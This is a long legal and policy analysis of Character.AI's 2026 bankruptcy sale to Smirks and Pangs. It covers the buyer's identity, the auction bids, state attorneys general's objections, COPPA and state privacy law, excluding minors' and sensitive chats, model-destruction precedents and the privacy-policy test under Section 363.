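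That rule would matter most for children's chats. According to Jones, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13 and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. If so, the buyer can't rely on the policy for those chats, because a child clicking "agree" doesn't count as a parent's permission. The company told the buyer it kept records of training data and consents, which should help separate the usable chats from the rest. The quality of those records is unknown, and the company's assurance about them may be one of the statements that lapse at closing.

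General law places some limits on a buyer. Jones points to two cases, cited by the attorneys general, in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022 it required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with personal information collected from children under 13 through the Kurbo programme. A separate order required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy models built on users' biometric information. A buyer that trained on unlawfully collected chats would risk having to destroy its models too. The finding that it has no liability for user interactions before closing would be a weak defence, because the buyer itself would have done the training after closing.

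It is still much better to have the rule before training starts. A model can retain personal details from its training data, and people can sometimes extract them. Deleting a user's chats later does not remove what the model has learned from them. Most of the other conditions could be adopted late and still protect users from then on, but a late rule on training might achieve little unless it required destroying the model.

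### The company's reply and the change in December

Character Technologies has argued that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. The clause ConductAtlas quotes does allow the company to disclose "certain information" in connection with a "sale of company assets". Even if the company is right, that would not resolve the complaint that the buyer would owe users nothing after the transfer.

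Character Technologies' December 2 announcement came closer to addressing that complaint. The company wrote that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform, and user information would transfer with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

Many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for two years, and a platform that reopened with no chat histories would be worth much less to them. That is a good argument against stripping every chat out of the sale, but not against limiting how the chats are used, because a buyer that wants them only to run the service gives up nothing by agreeing to use them only for that.

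The argument also doesn't apply to every account. North Carolina's attorney general put the number of current users at 12 million, Bot Mutiny reports, while the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025. Even allowing for duplicate and deleted accounts, millions probably belong to people who no longer visit. Those people don't need their chats transferred to continue a conversation. An order could delay the transfer of dormant accounts until their owners returned, though neither side appears to have proposed this publicly.

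The announcement contains one new protection. Under the terms of the transaction, the company wrote, no accounts of under-18 users "or their associated data" will go to Smirks and Pangs. In late November the attorneys general still described a sale that included more than 2.1 million minors' accounts, so the exclusion looks like a response to their objection. It meets a large part of their demand about children's chats, depending on how the company decides who is under 18. The announcement contains no new terms for adults on deletion requests, use or resale.

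The seller, Character Technologies, gives only a general assurance on those subjects. Its blog says Smirks and Pangs has committed to maintaining the platform's existing safety and privacy standards, which Character Technologies calls high. This is the seller's account of the buyer's intentions. The states also dispute that Character.AI upheld high standards, so a promise to maintain them will not reassure them much.

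The contract could still gain terms, because both sides reserved the right to amend it when they filed it. The sale hearing is now set for December 7 and 8. The consumer privacy ombudsman may prompt some changes. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reported on the day of the ombudsman's appointment that Oregon's attorney general had presented it as a win for users. According to North Carolina's account, the ombudsman's reports will propose protections for users. Smirks and Pangs could accept those proposals by amending the contract, and the judge could then include them in the sale order without giving the buyer a reason to withdraw.

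## Who the buyer is and how the $10 million bid ended

Duties in a sale order help users only if the buyer is willing and able to carry them out. For ten days in November, the public could not judge whether the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was either, because Character Technologies had not disclosed who was behind it. The company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A week later, Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, a package the company values at over $32 million.

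### From registration to approval in eleven days

The investors registered Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC in Delaware on Friday, November 13. Delaware doesn't require a new LLC to name its owners. The state record that Rijo consulted lists a file number and a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for other companies.

On Saturday, November 14, Character Technologies named the new company, Smirks and Pangs, as the stalking horse bidder for everything outside Disney's licence. Its three-page notice gave the price as $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities, including overdue sums on the 55 contracts the buyer would take over. Character Technologies told the court that Smirks and Pangs "does not have any connection to the Debtor" apart from those arising from their agreement.

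The one-day gap is probably not as bad as it looks. Inspecting the business, settling a price and reviewing 55 contracts would have taken longer than one night. The investors had most likely been talking to the company's bankers for weeks and registered their own company only when they needed one to sign the deal. November 14 was also the deadline for naming a stalking-horse bidder.

Two days later, Kai McPheeters signed the contract for the buyer, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, as "Authorized Signatory", a title that does not show who owns the company. The contract directs copies of the buyer's legal notices to Cooley LLP, a large law firm with many technology clients, Rijo reports.

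On November 19, Character Technologies asked the court for permission to keep the buyer's financial sponsor confidential. Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he made the approval conditional on the company revealing who was behind the bidder. Constantin puts the disclosure before the approval, but in both accounts the company had to identify the sponsor to get its lead bidder approved.

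The approval also denied one of the states' three requests, the rejection of Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. Several attorneys general announced their objection that same Tuesday, so their complaint about "an anonymous first bidder" was out of date almost immediately. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong spoke of "a shady buyer" in a statement reprinted in Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI*.

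### The company's case for secrecy

Bankruptcy filings are public by default, but a judge can protect confidential commercial information. Hong reports that Character Technologies called the sponsor's identity "commercially sensitive" and argued that publishing it could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. The company acknowledged that bankruptcy depends on public scrutiny and said it was withholding only what it believed necessary to protect the parties from harm.

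This has some merit. An investor planning to buy several AI companies may have to pay more if the sellers know about the plan in advance. Rivals might also drop out of an auction if they learned that a rich fund was bidding, which would hurt creditors.

The judge has to decide whether the buyer has improper ties to the seller, and outsiders can't check a "no connection" statement about an unnamed owner. The company could have given the name privately to the judge and the US Trustee, a common compromise, but the states would still have had to take the statement on trust.

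The timing also put the states at a disadvantage. The deadlines for objecting to the sale and to the choice of bidder both passed on November 18, a day before the company filed its request for secrecy, so anyone who met them had to object without knowing who the buyer was. Rival bids were due at noon on November 24, the day of the approval, so the company had probably already gained most of any competitive benefit the secrecy offered.

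### Why buyers use new companies, and the risk here

Investors routinely set up a new company for each acquisition. The company holds the purchased assets and takes on any later debts, so if the business fails, the investors' other businesses are usually safe. Lenders also like this arrangement because a new company has no existing creditors. The age and name of Smirks and Pangs are therefore poor evidence of bad intentions.

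The buyer's conduct after the sale matters much more for users' chats than for trucks or office furniture, where the seller would mainly care whether the money arrived. A judge could examine an established company's record of data breaches, complaints and dealings with regulators, but Smirks and Pangs has no such record. The disclosure of Octave helps somewhat, though an investment firm's record consists mostly of the companies it has backed, and it may never have run a consumer platform itself.

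The other concern is that the buyer might be unable to pay a large judgment. If Smirks and Pangs sold chats in 2027 in breach of the sale order and a court ordered it to pay $50 million, it would have to pay from its own assets, which would be the platform and whatever cash its owner had put in. The owner could lose its investment but ordinarily wouldn't owe the rest. The states also pointed out that the contract named no parent company, so no parent had guaranteed the buyer's obligations in it.

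The platform may not be a reliable source of money either. When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At that rate, Octave would lose as much as it paid in cash within about three months. It will have to cut costs sharply or keep adding money, and a second bankruptcy, which could put the chats up for sale again, is a realistic possibility.

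A sale order could reduce this risk by binding Octave's fund as well as Smirks and Pangs, or by requiring the buyer to set money aside. Under bankruptcy law, companies whose contracts the buyer takes over, such as server providers, can insist on evidence that the buyer will be able to perform those contracts, but users have no equivalent right.

### The states' complaints about the buyer

The first of several objections to the bidder in the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the November filing is that the contract names no parent company or investors. The bidder has since partly answered this. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, owns all of Smirks and Pangs. The News International more cautiously calls the fund a backer. Neither report identifies the fund's investors.

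That gap matters for the states' complaint about foreign investors. The contract allows such investors and provides for their names to go only to Character.AI. The states don't allege that any particular foreign investor is involved. Still, the arrangement offers little protection, because Character.AI will have sold its business, will probably shut down, and will have no reason to act on the names. A federal committee can review some foreign investments in companies that hold sensitive data on Americans, but the states would not necessarily learn of a review.

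The states also object that the only employee Smirks and Pangs would have to hire is Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. That statement excepted connections arising from the agreement, which appear to include this job, so it may be literally true. The concern is that a job with the buyer could influence someone advising the seller, though the Illinois summary gives no evidence that this happened. There is also an innocent explanation, since a platform under investigation in several states needs a lawyer who knows the cases.

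Users may have more reason to worry about staffing, because the buyer doesn't have to hire Character.AI's employees. Dupré reports that Disney has said it will take on most of them. Smirks and Pangs could therefore run the chatbots without many of the people who worked on their safety.

### The good-faith finding

Buyers in bankruptcy sales nearly always ask the judge to find that they acted in good faith, because that finding makes the sale very hard to undo. Under Section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, a successful appeal against a sale order doesn't cancel a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court put the sale on hold before it closed.

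Suppose Judge Shannon approves the sale on December 8, the states appeal, and the sale closes on December 31. Suppose an appeals court then decides the following summer that he should have required users' consent. Without a stay to pause the sale during the appeal, Smirks and Pangs would probably keep the chats. The states could still win on a narrower point if the court could correct that error without disturbing the sale.

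The states would have to move quickly to get a stay. A sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, but a judge can waive the wait, and buyers often ask for that. If the judge signed an order on December 8 and kept the usual wait, the sale could not close until December 22.

The appeals court that covers Delaware set out the test for good faith in *Abbotts Dairies*, a 1986 case. A buyer fails the test through fraud, collusion with the seller or other bidders, or an attempt to take grossly unfair advantage of other bidders. In that case, the buyer had offered the bankrupt company's chief executive a lucrative job, and the appeals court sent the case back because the bankruptcy judge had not decided whether the buyer acted in good faith. The job for Character.AI's lawyer raises a similar question, though the facts are much weaker.

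Based on the public evidence, Smirks and Pangs would probably pass the test. It faced a real rival at the auction and paid well above its first offer. Hiding an investor's name for ten days isn't fraud, especially when the seller openly asked the court to allow it. But the test mainly concerns how the buyer behaved during the sale, so passing it is little evidence of how the company will treat users. Passing also wouldn't protect the company if a state later sued over what it did with the chats.

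### The break-up fee

The proposed $350,000 fee was 3.5% of the $10 million cash bid. By Rijo's figures, Disney's $700,000 fee was also 3.5% of its $20 million bid, or about 4.8% of the $14.5 million that was new money. Fees of around 3% are common in bankruptcy sales, so the fee for Smirks and Pangs was slightly high but not extraordinary.

Delaware courts also ask whether a fee was necessary to preserve value for the creditors. A fee might be necessary if it attracted a bid that would not otherwise have come, or persuaded a bidder to do research that helped others price the assets. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Octave would have bid without one.

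The auction has made most of this argument moot. The runner-up offered more than twice the opening price, so the fee did not deter all competing bidders.

### The auction result

Character Technologies held the auction on December 1 and announced the winners the next day. The table compares the three known bids for the platform. The amount of the backup bid comes from Faisal. The last column shows the cash bid per US account, based on the 21.6 million US accounts in the company's March 2025 records.

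| Bid | Cash | Other consideration | Cash per US account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs, opening | $10 million | Assumed liabilities | $0.46 |
| Smirks and Pangs, winning | $24.7 million | Over $7 million | $1.14 |
| Immersive Holdings, backup | $22.5 million | Some, amount not reported | $1.04 |

The per-account figures also cover the rest of the platform, including nine patents, so they don't give the price of the chats alone. The winning bid excludes under-18 accounts, and without the 2.1 million declared minors it comes to about $1.27 per account.

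The company didn't itemise the other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It probably consists largely of liabilities the buyer will take over, since the opening bid included some of those too. Comparing $10 million with $32 million therefore exaggerates the increase; the cash rose about two and a half times.

The backup bid is a better guide to what creditors could lose if a privacy condition led Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. If Immersive then bought the platform, creditors would lose $2.2 million in cash, plus any difference in the other consideration and perhaps the break-up fee. That loss would be modest compared with the loss from a failed sale, although Immersive might object to the same condition.

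Delay could cost more, because if the company is still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, each month of waiting costs about a third of the winning cash bid. This is the best argument against a long pause while the states and the company work out how to protect the data. It is a much weaker argument against conditions that the judge could write into the order immediately.

Neither the platform sale nor Disney's licence is final until the court approves it, though some headlines already describe the platform as sold. The sale hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close both deals around December 31.

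Because Smirks and Pangs was the stalking horse, its victory also limits who can object at that hearing. Under the rules in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, parties can raise new objections to a winning bidder only if it was not a stalking horse. Someone who first learned of Octave on November 24 may therefore be too late to object. The states, however, filed their objection before the auction, and the rules also allow new objections to changes in a stalking horse's contract. The exclusion of under-18 accounts appears to be such a change, so the states should be able to challenge how the company plans to carry it out.

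## Leaving children's and other sensitive chats out of the sale

The deal that Character Technologies announced on December 2 leaves out the accounts of under-18 users, but the attorneys general had asked for a wider exclusion. In a passage Hong quotes from their November objection, they argue that state law bars the sale of users' chats that "either were created when they were minors or contain sensitive data". This would exclude a 20-year-old's chats from age 15 and a 40-year-old's chats about his depression. Under the current deal, both would apparently go to Smirks and Pangs.

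### The legal argument

The states' case for exclusion has three premises:

1. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law, requires a parent's verified permission before a company discloses personal information about a child under 13.
2. State laws protect more people and more kinds of data, including teenagers' data and adults' sensitive data.
3. Bankruptcy does not suspend either set of laws.

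If all of this is correct, the transfer itself would be illegal, and Judge Shannon couldn't fix that by imposing duties on the buyer. Excluding the chats is therefore a stronger demand than any of the October conditions.

The premise about bankruptcy is mostly sound, because a federal statute requires a company operating in bankruptcy to obey state law. Some courts have declined to apply the statute to companies that are only selling off their assets, but Character.AI is still running. Section 363 also supports the premise. Its test, as the privacy lawyer Kyle Miller explains in *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* (2025), applies when a debtor's privacy policy prohibits a transfer of personal data. The judge can then approve a sale that departs from the policy only after finding that nobody has shown a violation of "applicable nonbankruptcy law", so the objectors must show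 one. The two sides dispute whether Character.AI's policy prohibits the transfer, but the judge has some discretion either way. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he could restrict or block the sale of user data.

Chatbots have no special exemption from these laws. EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens*, a guide from a privacy advocacy group, lists COPPA and state limits on selling minors' data among the laws enforcers can use.

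The premise about state law is the weakest. Most state privacy laws don't count a transfer of data as a "sale" if the new owner takes over the business through a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy. California's law has this exception, provided the new owner uses the data consistently with the law. A buyer that keeps the app running fits the exception much better than a data broker, which may be one reason the company insists it is not selling to "a data buyer".

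The states can answer that the contract puts no limits on use, so the judge has no assurance that the buyer will stay within the exception. That is a good reason to limit how the buyer uses adults' chats, but a weaker reason to withhold them.

### COPPA and a buyer of the whole service

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA through a detailed rule, and state attorneys general can also sue under the law. Michigan's attorney general did so in April 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Balancing Support for Federal Frameworks with Enforcement Autonomy* (2025). The suit alleges that a streaming platform collected children's voice recordings, locations and IP addresses without their parents' verifiable consent. Character.AI's archive contains some of the same kinds of data.

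"Verifiable" means a child can't tick a box on a parent's behalf. The parent might sign a form, make a card payment or show an identity document.

The rule covers services directed at children under 13, and other services whose operator actually knows that a particular user is under 13. Character.AI's minimum age in the US was 13, so the company can argue that it didn't knowingly collect younger children's data. The Kentucky Attorney General points out that the platform had characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. If those characters made the service partly child-directed, the company would find it much harder to argue that it didn't know.

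The FTC amended the rule in 2025, effective June 23. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes, so the changes applied well before the bankruptcy. An operator now needs separate consent to share a child's data with third parties, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. A parent can agree to the service and refuse the sharing. Sharing that is integral to the service is exempt, but the FTC explained that disclosing data for payment, or to train AI, is not integral. The rule also forbids operators from keeping children's data indefinitely.

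The rule has no express exception for someone who buys the whole service. Character Technologies could argue that Smirks and Pangs isn't a third party, because the rule's definition of that term excludes a service's operator and the buyer will be the operator after the sale closes. On that reading, a parent who had agreed to let Character.AI hold a child's chats would have no new decision to make. The states could reply that the buyer is an outsider paying for data until the sale closes, and that the rule treats selling or transferring data as releasing it.

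The company's reading seems the more natural one where a parent gave permission. It does not help where no parent did, because the company cannot pass on permission it never had. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI failed to get parents' consent, so the company could lack permission for nearly every child under 13 on the platform.

The FTC made a similar distinction in 2000 in its case against Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop. The settlement would have let a suitable buyer take the customer data along with the whole business, but it required Toysmart to destroy any data it had collected in violation of COPPA.

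### Which chats the law protects

The states' demand covers four groups of chats, and the law protects some of them much better than others.

| Chats | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| By children under 13 | COPPA, and state laws that treat children's data as sensitive | The company may not know the child's age |
| By users aged 13 to 17 | State laws on minors' data | COPPA doesn't apply, and age limits vary by state |
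| By adults, from before they turned 18 | COPPA for anything they typed before 13; otherwise unclear | Many state rules depend on the user's current age |
| By adults, on health, sex or self-harm | State rules on sensitive data | Exceptions for business sales, and no general federal law |

The 14-year-old whose death led to the 2024 lawsuit was already too old for COPPA. Protection for teenagers depends on where they live. California requires companies to get consent from users aged 13 to 15 before selling their data, but not from older teenagers. Maryland bans companies from selling the data of anyone they knew or should have known was under 18. Texas requires a parent's permission before a digital service shares, discloses or sells a minor's identifying data, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*, which lists Character.AI among the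 companies being investigated. Texas didn't sign the November objection, though its rule is one of the clearer ones.

Legal protection is most doubtful for the 20-year-old with chats from when she was 15. California's rule applies when a company knows that a consumer "is" under 16, so a court could hold that it stopped protecting her on her sixteenth birthday. That would be an odd result, since growing up later did not make her any better able to judge the risk at 15. But the states would need a statute that covers old messages, or would have to rely on general consumer protection law.

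HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, does not normally cover chats with a "physician" character, though adults who confided in one might assume it does. The law applies to health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and a company that hosts role-play is not usually any of these.

State privacy laws give these chats more protection. By Miller's count, 19 states had broad privacy laws as of March 2025, and most of those laws treat health, sexual orientation, location and children's data as sensitive. In the other 31 states, users mostly had to rely on general consumer protection law. A judge who wanted to protect every user equally would therefore have to go beyond the law of some users' home states, and the buyer could reasonably question the judge's authority to do so.

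### Excluding accounts by age

Excluding accounts with a declared age under 18 would remove about one in ten US accounts, but filtering by birthdate has at least two problems.

The easier problem to fix is that some users will turn 18 before the sale closes. The figure of 2.1 million declared minors comes from records dated March 2025. If their ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, roughly 750,000 will have turned 18 by December 31, 2026, when the company expects to close the sale. The company has promised to leave out "accounts of under-18 users", which could mean people who are under 18 at closing or people who were under 18 when they signed up. If it means only those under 18 at closing, the buyer would get chats that hundreds of thousands of people wrote as minors.

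The court could deal with this by requiring the company to compare each message's date with the user's birthdate. The company could then hold back what the 20-year-old typed before she turned 18 and transfer the rest. She would keep her account, but her favourite character might no longer draw on the first two years of their conversation.

Children who gave false birthdates are harder to exclude. The exclusion still covers a ten-year-old who claimed to be 14, because he is a declared minor, but it misses one who claimed to be 19. Nobody knows how many children posed as adults. If they held one in ten of the remaining 19.5 million accounts, the exclusion would miss almost as many children's accounts as it caught.

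The company has other evidence of age. When it announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it said it would identify users under 18 by November 25, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. An order could exclude every account the company flagged as belonging to a minor, whatever birthdate the user gave. Adults flagged by mistake could prove their age and get their chats back. This would still miss children who got past the age checks, and probably many who left before the checks began.

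More checking might also create legal trouble for the company. COPPA's duties for a general-audience service depend on what the operator actually knows, so a company that searched old chats for phrases like "I'm in fourth grade" could take on duties towards children it had been able to treat as adults. A seller in a hurry has little reason to search, so the states will probably need the judge to order it if they want it done.

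### Sorting adults' chats by content

Adults' sensitive chats carry no equivalent of a birthdate, so a filter for them needs some other sign to go by.

According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026), the US Trustee's office listed the data that most needs an ombudsman's attention, including minors' data, health and demographic data, and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". The last item could describe almost every chat on the platform, so it is useless for deciding which chats to leave out of the sale, though it is reasonable guidance for an ombudsman.

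The least intrusive way to sort the chats is by character. The company could withhold every conversation with a character that presents itself as a therapist or doctor, without reading any of them. It could also use the risk scores it already gave to flagged users. Both methods would miss a lot, because people also confide in characters that play a classmate, a boyfriend or a fantasy creature. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and many of those probably took place with characters that claimed no qualifications.

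Finding these chats would mean searching the text, and a model would have to do most of the searching because there are far too many chats for people to read. This would be less intrusive than it sounds, because the company already filters chats for training and acknowledges that they may contain personal information, according to Jones. If Character Technologies ran the search on its own servers before the sale closed, no new company would see the chats.

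Accuracy is a bigger worry. Suppose 5% of conversations are sensitive, and a model finds 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would remove 47,500 sensitive ones and miss 2,500. It would also remove 47,500 harmless ones, half of all the conversations removed. These error rates are invented, but any filter that looks for something fairly rare has the same problem.

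Role-play makes the errors worse. A user may write a story about a soldier who wants to die, or play a character with an eating disorder, without describing herself. Another may describe her own illness as a character's. Even a careful human reader could not always tell which is which, yet legal protection usually depends on whether the information is about the user.

The company could try a rough version by December 31, using character types and existing risk flags. A proper content search would need testing and people to check some samples, and three weeks isn't long for that.

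### Models already trained on the chats

Leaving chats out of the sale doesn't change a model already trained on them. The company has said that under-18 accounts and "their associated data" will not transfer, but it lists its AI models among the assets that will. The most natural reading is that the buyer will get a model trained partly on children's chats, though not the chats themselves.

Kentucky's suit alleges that Character.AI was "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which quotes the suit. This suggests that people's old chats were later used for training. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a related claim that the company hid its use of children's data to improve the model and earn subscription revenue. These are allegations, though the company does train its models on users' conversations in general.

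The attorneys general rely on the FTC's model-destruction orders against WW International and Everalbum. Rijo reports that the Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in its letter to the judge. Jones says European regulators also see destroying a model as a possible response when a company has used personal data unlawfully, which could matter for the platform's users in Europe.

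These precedents give the states limited support because both FTC orders were settlements, so neither company made the agency prove in court that destroying a model was the right remedy. Judge Shannon would have to decide a contested question within weeks, on evidence about training that the states have not been able to examine fully. Jones wants him to pause the sale of the data and the models until the company can establish how it built the models. A pause would produce a better answer, but the company may not have the money to wait.

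There may be a cheaper solution than withholding the models. In 2024 Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other companies' language models alongside its own. If a current model is an outside model fine-tuned on users' chats, the buyer could go back to the outside model and repeat the fine-tuning without minors' chats, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The judge could let the buyer run the existing models for, say, six months while it did this, and then require it to destroy them. Retraining without minors' chats would cost much more for any model that the company trained from scratch partly on users' conversations.

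The News International reports that Disney's licence expressly excludes user chat histories. If the licensed technology includes a model trained on those histories, Disney would still get some benefit from them.

### What happens to chats that nobody buys

Leaving chats out of the sale keeps them from the buyer but doesn't delete them. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company promised only that minors' accounts won't go to Smirks and Pangs. The accounts will still belong to Character Technologies, which will have sold its platform and expects most of its staff to leave for Disney. Unless the court forbids it, the company could offer the accounts to someone else later.

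Storing the excluded chats safely may also be difficult. The News International reports that the buyer is taking over 58 server and AI infrastructure contracts. The seller would need to keep some storage of its own, pay for it with money that would otherwise go to creditors, and find someone to keep it secure. Two million minors' chats could be less safe with a company that has almost no employees than with a working business.

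Deletion would remove that risk, and COPPA favours it for chats the company collected from young children without permission. But some of the chats are evidence, and a company must generally preserve records it expects to need in a lawsuit, even after filing for bankruptcy. Kentucky is suing over children's use of the platform, several other states have been investigating, and families may still bring claims for damages. If the company wiped every minor's account in December, it could destroy the best proof of what its characters wrote to them.

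Some parents want to have the chats themselves. Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old in the 2024 lawsuit, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had treated her son's final conversations as trade secrets, and she objected to parents being told that a child's "last thoughts and words belong to a corporation" (Garcia, 2025). She has since settled her lawsuit. Jones writes that it is still unclear whether her son's chats remain in the company's dataset.

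The best approach is probably to preserve only the chats needed for lawsuits and delete the rest. Lawyers could list the accounts they need, and an independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy that nobody opens without a court's permission. Before deleting the other minors' chats, the company would tell them and their parents how to get a copy and wait about a month. The order would also need a date for destroying the custodian's copy, because people forget about old archives after lawsuits end.

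### The case against exclusion

The objection that exclusion lowers the price looks weak for minors' accounts. Smirks and Pangs agreed to pay $24.7 million in cash even though the terms leave those accounts out. Declared minors have also been unable to have open-ended chats since November 2025, so a buyer running the platform lawfully could earn little from continuing their chats.

Withholding adults' sensitive chats, however, would anger many of the people it protected. Users typically spend two hours a day on the platform, Smalley reports, and those with the most sensitive histories are likely to include some of the most devoted. If the company withheld every chat that touched on depression or sex, a user who had confided in one character for a year would lose that history.

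Exclusion could also create safety risks. A buyer without the old risk scores would not know which users had recently talked about suicide. A buyer that never received the minors' accounts would not recognise a 15-year-old who came back with a new birthdate. The company could reduce the second problem by giving the buyer a scrambled list of minors' email addresses, which would let the buyer spot a match without being able to read the addresses. That list would be data about minors, so the order would have to allow it explicitly.

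These objections are weak for under-13s, because the usefulness of a child's chats doesn't justify selling them if the company had no right to collect them. They are much stronger for adults' sensitive chats. Strict limits on use and resale would prevent many of the harms the states fear, and users would keep their histories. But limits only work if the buyer obeys them and keeps its servers secure. If the chats are left out of the sale, the buyer can't misuse them and hackers can't steal them from its servers.

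## The promise not to sell and whether users must consent

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," a sentence Constantin quotes from the states' objection. The company now wants to transfer millions of users' chats in a deal worth $24.7 million in cash. It argues that the policy allows this, and bankruptcy law treats the sale differently depending on whether the company is right.

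### Two clauses of one policy

The policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12 dates from July 1, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reproduces the policy's "Business Transfers" clause from a filing by the US Trustee. Under that clause, which doesn't mention bankruptcy, the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, a financing, a sale of company assets, or an acquisition of all or part of the business.

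The two clauses conflict only if selling the platform counts as selling personal information. Most users would probably think it does, since the buyer pays money and gets their chats. But most state privacy laws exempt transfers that accompany the sale of a whole business, so Character.AI can argue that its promise was about data brokers and not about a new owner. In other respects the legal definition can be broad. California's privacy law defines a sale as an exchange of data for money "or other valuable consideration", so a website that lets advertisers collect data in return for free services may be selling it without receiving any cash. A company that denies only sales for money could still make such arrangements.

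The US Trustee called the transfer clause ambiguous because it lets the company "disclose" information, not transfer or sell it. That distinction makes sense during negotiations, when a bidder might inspect some records and return them, but less sense at the closing of a sale, which the clause also covers, because the buyer then keeps the records. The phrase "certain information" is a bigger problem for the company because a user could reasonably take it to mean account and billing records, not two years of conversations with a character.

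The company's reading is probably still the better one, since courts usually let a specific clause qualify a general one. But courts also tend to interpret unclear terms against whoever wrote them, and the company could easily have added "including your chats".

An unclear policy has helped end a sale before. In 2013 the dating site PlentyOfFish planned to buy a bankrupt rival, True.com, whose database covered 43 million subscribers. The Texas attorney general objected that True.com's policy was ambiguous about whether customers could opt in or out, and PlentyOfFish withdrew, according to Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data*. Because PlentyOfFish withdrew, the judge did not have to decide what the policy meant.

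The US Trustee was also suspicious of the July 1 update, which came while the company was apparently trying to sell its assets. But the transfer clause doesn't seem to have changed, since ConductAtlas' *Business Transfer Disclosure* records the same wording in May. For the July update, ConductAtlas (2026) counted one sentence added, three removed and six modified in a 308-sentence document. The changes it captured were mostly interface text, such as text about subscriptions and ad breaks. It is less clear what the company told people who joined in 2022 or 2023. The US Trustee asked it to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had notified users of changes.

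The rest of the policy gives American users fairly little control. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, the company told the court that it doesn't share chat content for advertising and that British and EU users can opt out of model training on their data. It described no such opt-out for Americans. Terms.Law, a legal information site, notes that the policy asks users not to include sensitive personal information, even though the platform has therapist characters.

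### When bankruptcy law restricts the sale

Congress wrote the current rule because of the Toysmart case. Toysmart, a toy shop majority-owned by Disney, had promised customers it would never share their information with third parties. When it failed, it offered its customer list for sale. About 40 states opposed the Federal Trade Commission's settlement, which still allowed a sale. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

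In 2005 Congress added privacy language to Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works in steps:

1. **Did the company have a restrictive policy?** The rule applies if the company gave users a policy that prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties, and the policy was in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Otherwise, the judge treats the sale like any other.
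2. **Is the sale consistent with that policy?** If it is, this rule doesn't stand in the way, and the judge need not appoint an ombudsman.
3. **If not, the court needs an ombudsman.** The judge orders the US Trustee to appoint an independent person at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman advises on what consumers would gain or lose in privacy, and on alternatives that would reduce the losses.
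4. **The judge holds a hearing and weighs the sale.** The Code requires "due consideration" of its facts, circumstances and conditions.
5. **The judge makes a finding about other law.** To approve the sale, the judge must find that nobody has shown it would violate applicable law outside bankruptcy.

Character.AI says that its policy permits the sale and that the judge should therefore stop at the second step. The states can argue that the promise not to sell for money is a restriction, and that accepting the $24.7 million would breach it. If the judge agrees with the states, he can still approve the sale, but only after going through the remaining steps.

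The Code defines personally identifiable information narrowly. The definition covers mainly contact and payment details that people provide to get a product or service, such as a name, an email address or a credit card number. Other information counts only if disclosing it would let someone contact or identify the person, so a chat about an eating disorder may not qualify by itself. This makes little difference here, because the buyer would receive email addresses along with the chats. But a company that sold chats without names and addresses might avoid the rule, even if the conversations contained enough clues to identify someone.

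### Lucy Thomson's appointment

The US Trustee chose Thomson, a data privacy expert, as ombudsman on November 18. Her brief goes beyond personal information as the Code defines it. According to Nguyen, it covers user accounts, chat data and "AI-related assets and platform operations", so she can presumably look at the models as well as the chats.

She had not yet issued her reports or made any recommendations public when Bot Mutiny covered her appointment on December 2. She was appointed less than three weeks before the December 7 hearing. The ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy filed his report six weeks after the judge ordered that one be appointed.

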